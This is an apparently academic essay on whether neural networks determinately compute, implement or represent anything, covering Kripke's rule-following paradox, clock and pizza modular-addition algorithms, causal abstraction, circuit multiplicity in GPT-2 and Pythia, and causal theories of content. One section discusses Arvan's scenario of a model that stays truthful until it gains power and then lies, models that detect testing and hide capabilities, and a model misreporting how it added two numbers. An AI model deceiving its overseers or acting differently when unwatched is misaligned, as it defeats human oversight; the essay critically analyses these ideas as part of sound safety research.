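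Hardware breakdown is less of a problem. Engineers have the weights and the code for combining them, so if a faulty chip produces a strange activation, they can run the same weights and code on another chip and compare the results. This check relies on the intentions of the designers of the code and chips, as Kripke said it would, but the designers can tell us what they intended. However, their intentions don't extend to the weights, because nobody chose those individually.

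Suppose a small network running on faultless hardware adds each column of digits and drops every carry. Given 19 + 19, it outputs 28, like Smith. The weights determine which *function* from inputs to outputs it computes, namely addition without carrying. They also contain the evidence about its *algorithm*, the steps it takes from input to output. But we can't tell from the weights which *rule* to judge its outputs against, because they are the same whether the network is adding badly or doing carry-free addition perfectly.

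### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have studied the algorithm question most closely in networks that do modular addition. On a clock face, eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. A network that adds modulo 59 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. Researchers can test every pair, which leaves no untested inputs on which the network could follow a quus-like rule instead.

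An early analysis found that such networks use what researchers call the "clock" algorithm. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle θa, where θ is a fixed step, and represents it by the coordinates (cos θa, sin θa). It then multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers to get those of their sum, as in the identity

cos θ(a + b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb.

Each possible answer c receives the score cos θ(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer. On an ordinary clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, where 2 is.

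*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that some networks do the same task differently. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the steps, a "pizza" network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies at 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, so the answer is again 2. But the midpoint is inside the circle, and it is closer to the centre the further apart the two numbers are. This weakens the scores, which become

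|cos(θ(a − b)/2)| cos θ(a + b − c).

The numbers 8 and 2 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. The networks use several circles with different steps, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another.

A clock network and a pizza network can give the same answer to all 3,481 sums. Whether they compute the same function depends on whether the output includes the scores they give each possible answer. But they clearly use different steps, which researchers established by looking inside the networks. So we can determine from the weights which algorithm a network uses, even when we can't tell from its answers alone.

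It isn't always so clear which rule a network has learned. *The Clock and the Pizza* also reports that some networks run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once, and that the learned algorithm switches sharply between the two types as researchers vary the network's width and attention strength. The doubling step is also a summary of what the relevant layer does. The original researchers checked it by running every input through that layer, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* later explained how the layer does the doubling, by approximating an integral.

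*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then argued that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, remainders identify a number. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. In one pizza network, a neuron that is strongly active for some number is also strongly active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below, so its group of neurons tracks something like a remainder on division by 4. Several such groups together identify the answer, and the same pattern appears in a clock network.

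Nobody disputes the activations here. Whether there are two algorithms or one depends on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm. This is an instance of the more general problem that several algorithmic explanations can fit the same network.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They found two main parallel paths that together give 95. One estimates the size of the answer and favours numbers around 92. The other deals with the last digits. It includes an internal feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feature favours answers ending in 5.

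When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found no such procedure when they traced the computation. They worked with a simplified replacement for parts of the model, so they may have missed something, but the two paths they found are enough to explain the answer.

A model's own account is therefore poor evidence about its algorithm, but the model may still have learned addition. A person who counts on their fingers and then describes the method taught in school has misreported how they got 95, but the answer is still right and they still meant addition by "plus".

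### Longer sums and the people who ask for them

Barman and colleagues tested models trained on addition with sums longer than any in their training data. Accuracy was nearly perfect at familiar lengths and collapsed beyond them. They also examined six remedies from earlier work. Some extended the range considerably, but accuracy still collapsed at longer lengths. They take this to be what the plus/quus problem predicts.

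I think this misreads Kripke. The sceptic makes no prediction about what anyone will answer, and would raise the same doubt about a model that never failed. The collapse shows that these models don't compute addition at those lengths, which is a discovery about their function. Barman and colleagues are more convincing when they say that no finite list of successes proves that a model has learned a rule. They propose to test for this more directly by asking a model to write down the general formula behind a word problem and apply it to new numbers. This should detect models that have memorised particular cases, but a model may state one procedure and use another, as with the sum of 36 and 59.

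In his own solution, Kripke gives up on finding a fact about the individual. He holds that we are entitled to say Jones means addition by "plus" if Jones's answers agree with ours often enough, especially on simple sums, and his wrong answers aren't bizarre. Many language models would pass this test. Barman and colleagues see a difference, because other people continually correct a speaker, while a model is only tested against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* similarly argues that training can teach language models to follow rules only to the extent that someone holds the models accountable for what they produce. The contrast is fair for a network in a laboratory but weaker for one in wide use, since users complain about wrong answers and developers retrain the model.

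The people who ask the network for sums supply one standard of correctness. Someone who types "19 + 19" wants 38, so 28 is wrong for their purposes whatever the network has learned. It is harder to say whether 28 is also wrong by a standard of the network's own. Any such standard would have to come from something besides the weights, such as how the network was trained.

### Arvan's impossibility argument

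The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion from these puzzles. His Scientific American opinion article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), summarises a proof from a paper in *AI & Society*. The proof is supposed to show that nobody can reliably tell what a language model has learned, and hence that nobody can reliably align one with human values.

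The proof combines Kripke's paradox with Nelson Goodman's older riddle about "grue" things, which switch from green to blue at a certain date. Every emerald people have examined so far has been green, which is what we would expect whether all emeralds are green or all are grue. Goodman asked why we should predict that future emeralds will be green rather than blue. His riddle is about evidence, since there will be a fact about what colour the emeralds turn out to be, whereas Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any fact about which rule someone is following.

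Arvan's version of grue is a model that tells humans the truth until it gains power over them at the start of 2026, and then lies. Before that date, it behaves exactly as a truthful model would. The date has passed, but any later one would work equally well. Arvan argues that looking inside the model doesn't help, because researchers can observe its workings in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet, and no safety test has put a model in real control of humanity. For every well-behaved function that fits the evidence, infinitely many others fit it equally well but later misbehave. Arvan concludes that however much evidence we collect, the model is far more likely to be misaligned than aligned.

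But a truthful model and one that will lie in 2026 can't share both their weights and their inputs. A model's output can depend on the date, or on its having power, only if its input indicates these things and its weights respond to them. Researchers can therefore tell a model that it is 2027 and that it runs the power grid, or search for internal states that respond to dates or to signs of supervision. They might miss the relevant state, and the model might recognise the test. Still, this is a problem of underdetermination, which further evidence can reduce.

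The claim about probability is weaker still, because it relies on counting functions. Suppose engineers train a network on 2,785 of the 3,481 sums modulo 59 and hold back the other 696. The number of functions that fit the training sums is 59^696, or more than 10^1,232, and exactly one of them gives the right answer to every held-back sum. If every function were equally likely, the network would have no realistic chance of learning modular addition. In practice, networks often learn it from part of the table, because training favours some functions enormously over others. Training might also favour bad functions, but we can't find that out by counting them.

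A forum post called *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* answers a related set of criticisms, though not Arvan's. It concedes that a network could in principle hide deception so well that no method would detect it. But it distinguishes what is possible for some network from what is true of the networks that training produces. No general method can prove how every program will behave, yet engineers have proved important properties of particular programs, including versions of the Linux kernel. The post presents similar success with neural networks as a plausible hope, but doesn't claim it is likely.

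Arvan is right that no finite set of tests rules out every alternative. But the conclusion that research can never tell us what a model has learned follows only if knowledge requires ruling out every alternative. By that standard, nobody knows that a bridge will stand tomorrow, since all the measurements so far are also consistent with the bridge falling at midnight.

Unlike bridges and emeralds, models may behave differently because someone is testing them. Arvan says that language models detect when they are being tested and hide what they can do. This is a good reason to take late betrayal seriously. Another is the possibility of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model learns an aim that matches the intended one only in training. However, we know about such behaviour from the same kind of research that Arvan says can't show what models have learned.

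If the argument worked, we also couldn't know what other people mean or intend. "Honest until elected" fits the record of a politician who has never held office just as well as "honest" does. Arvan recommends that we control models as we control people, with police, military force and social incentives. But any evidence gathered before 2030 that a model "obeys when threatened" would fit "obeys when threatened until 2030" equally well. So if the argument works, we have no more reason to trust deterrence than to trust safety tests.

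Kripke's paradox doesn't help Arvan here. Arvan needs there to be a fact about what a model has learned, so that the model can be misaligned without our knowing it. If Kripke's sceptic is right, there is no such fact. In that case, a model that passes every test isn't secretly following a bad rule, because it isn't determinately following any rule. It might still do terrible things when it gains power, but that depends on the function its weights compute, which the paradox doesn't affect.

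## Does a network's causal structure settle what it computes and where?

Researchers distinguished clock networks from pizza networks by tracing the steps inside them. They assumed that the weights and activations determine which steps a network takes. Philosophers were already debating that assumption in the 1980s, because it is hard to say what makes a machine run one program rather than another.

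### The stone and the traffic light

On the simplest account, an object implements a program if we can pair the object's states with the program's so that the two sequences match. Suppose a stone warming in the sun passes through 10, 14, 19 and 23 degrees, and a traffic light program passes through red, green, amber and red again. If we pair 10 with red, 14 with green, 19 with amber and 23 with red, the stone counts as implementing the program. We can do the same with anything that passes through enough different states. Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 used such arguments to claim that almost any object implements almost any program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out that these "triviality arguments" treat the program's state at each moment as one undivided item and put hardly any limits on the pairing.

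The usual reply is that the pairing covers only what actually happened. A traffic-light program also specifies that the light would have changed early if a pedestrian had pressed the button, and nothing about the stone corresponds to the button. Chalmers therefore required an object to have separate parts that match the parts of the program's state and affect one another in the same pattern. A stone fails this test. A neural network has thousands of separate parts, and engineers can change any of them and see what follows, so it seems the test should give a clear answer.

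### Swapping values in a small circuit

*Causal abstraction* makes Chalmers's idea precise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a mapping between them under which interventions on the two have matching effects. The earlier task of comparing two pairs of items gives a small example. Let each of the inputs A1 to A4 be 0 or 1. The algorithm has three steps:

B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise

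B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 if B1 = B2, and 0 otherwise.

A small network can do the same job. Write x1 to x4 for its inputs and ReLU for the function that turns negative sums into zero. Then let

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

y = |(h1 + h2) − (h3 + h4)|.

An output of 0 means "alike". The natural mapping puts B1 in units h1 and h2, which are both zero exactly when the first pair matches, and puts B2 in h3 and h4.

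Researchers test the mapping with *interchange interventions*, in which they run the network on one input and replace some of its activations with those from a run on another input. On (1, 1, 1, 0) the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so y is 1. On (0, 1, 0, 0) the second pair matches, so h3 and h4 are both 0. If we copy these two zeros into the first run, y becomes 0 and the answer changes to "alike". The algorithm predicts this, because B1 was already 1 and the swap sets B2 to 1. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts, is 100% here.

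Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Suppose p and q are two variables of an algorithm, and a network has one neuron with the value p + q and another with the value p − q. Neither neuron's value depends on p alone, but half their sum is always p. To change p from 0 to 1 while q stays at 1, we have to change both neurons, from (1, −1) to (2, 0). A direction in the space of activations therefore encodes p. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks generally encode variables like this, in directions or in flat subspaces made up of several directions. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network to compare pairs, they couldn't match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons, but they could find a match after rotating the space of activations.

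### Any algorithm on any network

A rotation is one kind of *alignment map*, an invertible function that redescribes a layer's activations before anyone swaps parts of them. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what follows if it can be any invertible function at all. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that does the task, given five assumptions:

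- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

The theorem holds roughly because, if no two inputs produce the same activation, each activation identifies the whole input, and a complicated enough map can recover from it any variable that an algorithm uses. And because some activation produces each output, the map can send every swap to an activation that gives the required answer. The theorem covers only swaps whose new values come from other runs, which are the swaps researchers normally make. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer, the usual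 kind of language model, if we ignore rounding. They concede that the third can fail.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses a circuit to show how odd a map can be. The circuit computes D1, whether the first pair matches, and D2, the final answer, directly from all four inputs, then outputs D2. The second pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 are equal, so we can describe the circuit as containing B2, whether the second pair matches, even though it doesn't seem to check this. Under this description, setting B1, whether the first pair matches, to 1 means fixing D1 at 1 and also rewiring D2 so that it compares only the second pair.

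Sutter and colleagues also tested such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave a coin to". The algorithm they tried to align with the models has a single internal variable, which records the order of the names, and it outputs the name of the person who isn't giving. The models came from Pythia, a family of language models released for research, and had 31 million to 410 million parameters. When the alignment maps were themselves small neural networks, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models of every size whose weights were still random. The maps could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, although neither had learned the task.

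A model with random weights has learned nothing about who gives coins to whom. If its answers fit the algorithm after a swap, the knowledge must have come from training the map. In another experiment, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the map's training data, which supports this explanation. The method is therefore weak, because a high score doesn't mean that the network runs the algorithm.

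The theorem is more troubling because it holds even if we know every weight and can make every swap. Matching interventions therefore can't determine which algorithm a network runs unless something limits the maps. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables the network encodes in some other way, but if we allow any map, every algorithm fits and we have no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity.

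### Which maps are legitimate?

There is a reasonable case for linear maps. Each layer begins with weighted sums, so it can use linearly encoded information in a single step. Linear maps also gave more plausible results in the Pythia experiments. The largest model began to do the naming task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most powerful non-linear maps scored nearly 100% throughout, even before training. The linear maps' accuracy rose roughly as the model's own did. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read this as support for the linear representation hypothesis, but say they can't justify the inference formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that linear maps, like non-linear ones, can learn part of the task themselves.

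Not every network encodes its variables linearly. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size, so one direction held the same symbol at several positions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* mentions this case but says nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly and uses. Linearity therefore looks like a good working assumption about these models, though future findings could overturn it.

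Geiger, Harding and Icard, who wrote that paper, don't make linearity part of the definition of implementation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map, because we can use even a bizarre map to control the network. But they deny that every such claim is explanatory. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she does it by checking each pair for sameness, we should expect her to manage a pair of arrows as well. An explanation that fits only the shapes and faces we showed her gives us no reason to expect this. A good map should likewise work on inputs that nobody used to construct it. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle new versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

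This is the best answer to the theorem. We choose the range of inputs, but whether a map keeps working across it depends on the network. The maps that failed on new names also fail this test. But the test picks out a single algorithm only if exactly one has a map that generalises, and some tasks have no further inputs to try.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of XOR

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual standards for an explanation have *identifiability*, meaning that they leave exactly one acceptable explanation. They used XOR, a logical operation that has only four possible input combinations and is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute it, then listed every explanation that met the standards.

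They first looked for circuits, here meaning subsets of the network's neurons and connections that compute XOR on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. In a second search, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms out of 56 possible formulas for XOR. Both fitted, and the search found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy. They assigned variables directly to groups of neurons and trained no alignment maps, so a rule against non-linear maps wouldn't have reduced these numbers.

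As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had a unique mapping to an algorithm, and none had a unique circuit with a unique interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

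Méloux and colleagues call two explanations of a network *incompatible* if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By this definition, two explanations can coexist if one describes the network in more detail than the other, or if they explain different behaviours.

By this definition, however, two explanations can be incompatible even though both are true. Consider a network that computes XOR twice and adds the results:

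a = x1 + x2, b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), c = ReLU(x1 − x2), d = ReLU(x2 − x1)

t = (a − 2b) + (c + d).

The network answers "true" if t is more than 0.5. Each bracket contributes 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are the same, so we can delete a and b, or delete c and d, without changing any answer. The units a and b compute "at least one but not both", while c and d compute "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These are different algorithms in different places, and the network runs both, so it is redundant but not indeterminate.

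Some of the readings may also fail stricter tests. On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the unit a has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. It looks like an OR gate if we count 1 and 2 as "true", and like an AND gate if we count only 2. Both readings fit its activity on all four inputs. But if we copy the value of a from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0), t rises from 0 to 1 and the answer changes. If a computed AND, the answer would stay the same, because AND is false for both inputs, so we can reject the AND reading. Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions like this one to score mappings only in their second search.

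That still leaves 159 mappings that survived every swap. They can't all be complete explanations, and one could require an explanation to account for every active part of the network, as the original form of causal abstraction does. For the network that adds two results, this requirement rules out both partial explanations and leaves the true one. Méloux and colleagues recommend this direction. They doubt that simplicity alone will help, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Their result shows that current standards don't narrow the explanations down to one. Because they had full access to the network, this is the closest thing in this literature to evidence of indeterminacy, but it doesn't rule out that better standards would leave only one explanation.

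### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Nobody can list all the circuits in a real language model, but researchers can find one circuit and then search for another that avoids it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the task of naming the person who receives something. Their circuits consist of connections, or edges, between the model's attention heads (which move information between words) and its other components. They counted a circuit only if it could do the task with every other edge set to zero.

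Two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289, both gave the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in the two combined. The circuits from 20 searches used 7,382 different edges in total, and only 11 of those edges were in all 20 circuits. For each of eight other tasks, two circuits overlapped by between 5% and 11%.

Earlier work had found backup components in GPT-2, which take over when researchers disable the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different, because all of them are active when the model runs normally. One of their own results casts some doubt on this. When they removed the first circuit and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. The model therefore doesn't simply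 contain two independent ways of doing the task, because the second circuit either depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first or works only when the rest of the model is disabled.

The 11 edges that all the circuits shared also suggest a common core. Alone, they reached more than 90% accuracy, and a chain of three edges reached 86.7%. The chain runs from the input through an early component and one late attention head to the output. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The edges probably belong to other routes too, because if they mattered only as links in this chain, cutting two would do no more harm than cutting one. Chen and colleagues also found accurate circuits that avoid all three edges, but only after splitting the task in two by the order of the names.

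They explain the abundance of circuits mathematically. To a first approximation, each edge adds a small contribution to the output. There are so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets must add up to almost the same total. If the right name scores well above the alternatives, small differences between the totals don't change the answer. This suggests that finding one circuit tells us less than we might have hoped about how the full model reaches its answer.

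Other differences between circuits come from the methods. Chen and colleagues changed the order in which one popular algorithm considers the attention heads, which should make no difference, and obtained different circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two methods on six tasks in five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical, whereas one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. At least one of these methods must be detecting something other than how the model does the task.

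### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Circuits that share few edges might still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. The input contains a sequence of unrelated words and later repeats the start of that sequence, and the model has to supply the next word. The circuits for common and rare words differed, which could suggest that the models use a special mechanism to copy rare words.

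But the circuits for rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most circuits shared recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance, and activations from runs on common and rare words proved interchangeable when swapped. The researchers also built small models that use one of two rules to solve a task, depending on a cue, and their tests detected the difference. They conclude that the search algorithm picks one of a set of equivalent circuits, and that finding different circuits doesn't mean the model uses different mechanisms.

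In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes this for the naming task in GPT-2. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to switch off an edge and how to score a circuit, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the chosen threshold. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about how the model works, of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41% of cases) attributed the behaviour mainly to a large set of parts in the early layers, while the next most common (28%) attributed it to a small set in the late layers.

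If the circuits were all equivalent, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found a value of 0.015. This is good evidence that the circuits aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they involve different mechanisms. Many of the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so they had hardly captured the behaviour. For accurate circuits, kappa depends on a few errors. If two circuits are each right on 95 sentences out of 100 and wrong on a different five, they agree on 90, but kappa is slightly below zero. They could still share a mechanism and fail on different sentences because each lacks a different minor part of it.

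Mahale's controls also reduce the disagreement. When the statements mentioned only early, middle or late layers, and the circuits had to be the same size, the statements conflicted 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits of matching size. So the circuits carry some information about the model. The study covers one model and one task. Most of the instability it measures comes from the analysts' choices, with the network held fixed, so it is evidence of weak methods.

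Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons at a time in three small language models and tested all 4,096 subsets. The questions took two steps. For example, the model reaches the answer "Scar" to a question about *The Lion King* by way of "Simba". When Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a run on the first step alone, which asks for the main character, the model preferred the intermediate answer for 28 of the 32 questions. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preference. Either subset can therefore be a cause of the answer without being the only one.

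Yavuz also studied a model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other cities also did almost nothing. Their activity was nearly the same for every question. The model needed this activity to work properly, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular city. A second kind of intervention was enough to correct the mistake of thinking that they did, so the first result had only left their role underdetermined.

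### Features and equivalence classes

Some differences between explanations are only differences in numbering. If we exchange h1 and h3 in the network that compares pairs, and move their connections with them, every answer and intermediate value stays the same. This is called *permutation symmetry*. Four units allow 24 such arrangements, and a layer of 1,000 units allows more than 10^2,567. Two training runs can therefore produce the same mechanism in different units, but this doesn't make it unclear which unit does what in either network. We can also double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, so that its activation doubles but it passes on the same amount.

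Statisticians deal with such cases by asking for less than a unique answer, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend the same approach for interpretability. They define an *equivalence class* as a set of hypotheses that we can't tell apart by the ways we interact with the model. A quantity is identifiable up to equivalence if we can determine from the evidence which class is right, though not which member. They compare this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which we can't distinguish by looking at them or weighing them but can with a magnet. A new kind of intervention can likewise split a class of explanations that seemed equivalent. An equivalence class is therefore evidence of underdetermination, but it is evidence of indeterminacy only if no possible interaction would split it further.

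A sparse autoencoder's features can vary with its size and with the random numbers from which its training starts. To see why size matters, suppose a model has the activation (1, 0) for text about rain, (0, 1) for text about cold and (1, 1) for text about sleet. An autoencoder with two directions will represent sleet as rain plus cold. One with three may well give sleet its own direction, because training rewards it for using as few directions as possible for each text. Both autoencoders reproduce the same model's activations perfectly.

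Joshi and colleagues say that a sparse autoencoder gives one efficient description of the activations, and that nobody has established that its features are the unique set of concepts the model uses. Even the scores researchers use to check whether a feature has a sensible meaning can be high for features that reflect random structure. Some methods do offer guarantees. A "sparse shift autoencoder", which learns from pairs of texts that differ in some respects, provably finds the concepts that vary, up to permutation and rescaling. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data.

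Later layers may reveal whether the model itself separates sleet from rain and cold. If those layers respond to rain and to cold but never specifically to sleet, two directions describe the model better than three. If one circuit uses rain and another uses sleet, the model uses both, and there is no single correct list of features. The fact that different autoencoders find different features shows that the method doesn't settle what the model represents, but it doesn't by itself show that nothing does.

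Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, welcomes this variety. Besides directions, a language model can use distances between activations as vehicles, because its attention heads compare activations with each other. A recurrent network that compresses everything into one vector has no operation for such comparisons. We could still measure distances between its vectors, but they aren't vehicles, because the network doesn't use them. A network's causal structure can therefore rule out some candidate vehicles even if the network has several kinds.

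The level of detail matters in a similar way. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole components were very consistent. Typically, about 89% of the components that mattered for one example also mattered for at least half of the other examples of the same task. But removing the circuit for one task harmed other tasks almost as much. Removing a circuit made of single neurons mainly harmed its own task, but the consistent share dropped to about 4%. A component that serves many tasks and a neuron that matters for only some examples can both be real parts of how the model works, but neither is a vehicle for the whole task and only that task, and a model may not contain such a vehicle.

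## Can causes and correlations fix what a state represents?

Even when researchers agree on which unit, direction or circuit is the vehicle, they still have to say what it represents. The obvious candidate is whatever outside the network activates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces interest in causal theories of content to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. Suppose someone photographs Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photo looks just as much like Trudy, but it is a photo of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera. Likewise, on the simplest causal theory, a state represents dogs because dogs cause it.

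### Dretske's indicators

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from information instead of causes. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, writes the early version of the condition as

P(F|N) = 1,

where N is the internal state and F is what it indicates. A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door only if it never rings otherwise.

Suppose the engineers test the collar unit on 100 photos of each kind in the table. It is active on 210 photos, of which 135 show dogs and 165 show collars. So P(dog|active) is 0.64 and P(collar|active) is 0.79. The probability is higher for "dog or collar", at 0.98, but only a category as broad as "animal" reaches 1.

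Dretske therefore required a perfect correlation only while the system is learning. Afterwards the state can be active without the thing it indicates, and then it misrepresents. If the collar unit was active only on dogs during training, and so represents dogs, it makes an error when it responds to a collared cat. But every dog in the training photos wore a collar, so P(collar|active) was also 1, and if the unit represents collars, its response to the cat is correct.

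Buckner objects that correlations during learning are hardly ever perfect, and that people go on learning for decades. A classifier's training at least has a definite end, when the engineers stop changing its weights. But another objection, from Jerry Fodor, still applies. If a collared cat had turned up just before training ended, the unit would probably have been active on it too. It is therefore unclear why we should say the unit learned to indicate "dog" rather than "dog or collared cat".

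Dretske's later work allows weaker correlations between a state and what it represents. This makes error possible but leaves too many candidates for what the state represents. Buckner gives the example of a state that controls a bird's feeding movements and correlates to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks. Dretske then proposed that a state represents what it has acquired the function of indicating, so its content depends on the history of learning as well as on correlation.

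### Why not "dog or collared cat"?

Fodor's question about the cat is the disjunction problem, which he made famous in 1984.

One reply counts only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. Fodor answered that the state might then represent "dog in good light", and something else when the light is bad. It's also unclear which conditions are normal for the collar unit, because all the dogs in the training data wore collars but many dogs don't.

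According to Robert Rupert's "best test" theory (1999), which covers only terms for natural kinds, a state represents the kind whose members most reliably cause it. The unit is active on 135 of the 200 dogs, or 67.5%, and on 70 of the 100 cats, so on these photos alone it represents cats. Rupert would count the system's whole history, though. If the unit was also active on 95% of the 500 training dogs, the figure for dogs rises to 87% and the unit represents dogs. Another 500 photos of bare-necked dogs would bring the figure back down to 67.5%. The unit would then represent cats again without any change to the network's weights, which is hard to accept.

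### How far along the chain?

A dog causes the unit's activity by way of reflected light, a camera sensor and a grid of pixels, and each of these is also a cause of that activity. Philosophers use the term "distance problem" for the question of which of these causes the activity represents. Appealing to normal conditions doesn't settle this question, because even in good light the dog affects the unit only through the pixels.

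Correlation is strongest with the nearest link in the causal chain. In the earlier test on collared dogs and wolves, the unit carried 0.71 bits of information about whether the animal was a dog, but a full bit about the pixels, because the pixels completely determine whether the unit is active. If the strongest correlation fixed the content, the unit would represent a pattern of pixels, and so would every other unit in the classifier.

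Neuroscientists have the same choice when they describe a neuron as representing a face rather than the light on the retina. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that talk of representation gives them a convenient way to justify studying distant causes and skipping the ones in between. This is a good account of why such talk is useful, but it makes the choice of cause depend on what the researchers want to explain.

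### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the thought that mistakes depend on correct responses. A fox can make someone think "dog" only because dogs can. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a state means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause the state;
2. for any other things, Ys, that actually cause the state, their power to do so depends on the power of Xs to do so, and not the other way round;
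3. this dependence holds at a single time.

The third condition deals with cases like that of Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food made it salivate earlier, but salivation doesn't mean "food".

Suppose the collar unit has one group of incoming connections that responds to collars and another that responds to dogs' muzzles. If engineers cut the collar connections, collared cats can no longer activate the unit, but dogs still can. To stop dogs from activating it, the engineers would have to cut both groups, which would also stop collared cats. So the cats' influence depends on the dogs', but not the reverse. The unit therefore means "dog", and its response to a collared cat is a mistake, which is the answer Fodor wants.

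But we could also break the link by changing the dogs. If breeders produced dogs without muzzles and dog owners stopped using collars, dogs would no longer activate the unit, but collared cats still would. The cats' influence then doesn't depend on the dogs'. Both depend on the visual pattern that a collar or muzzle produces, so the unit seems to represent that pattern, and the distance problem returns. If there are several such patterns, each with its own connections, no single link supports all the others, so Fodor's conditions assign no content.

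Sometimes two causal links depend on each other. When nobody could tell jadeite from nephrite, anything that stopped one from causing the thought "jade" would have stopped the other too, so the thought couldn't mean either. Similarly, if a unit responded only to dark bands on fur, anything that stopped collared dogs from activating it would also stop collared cats, so the unit couldn't represent either.

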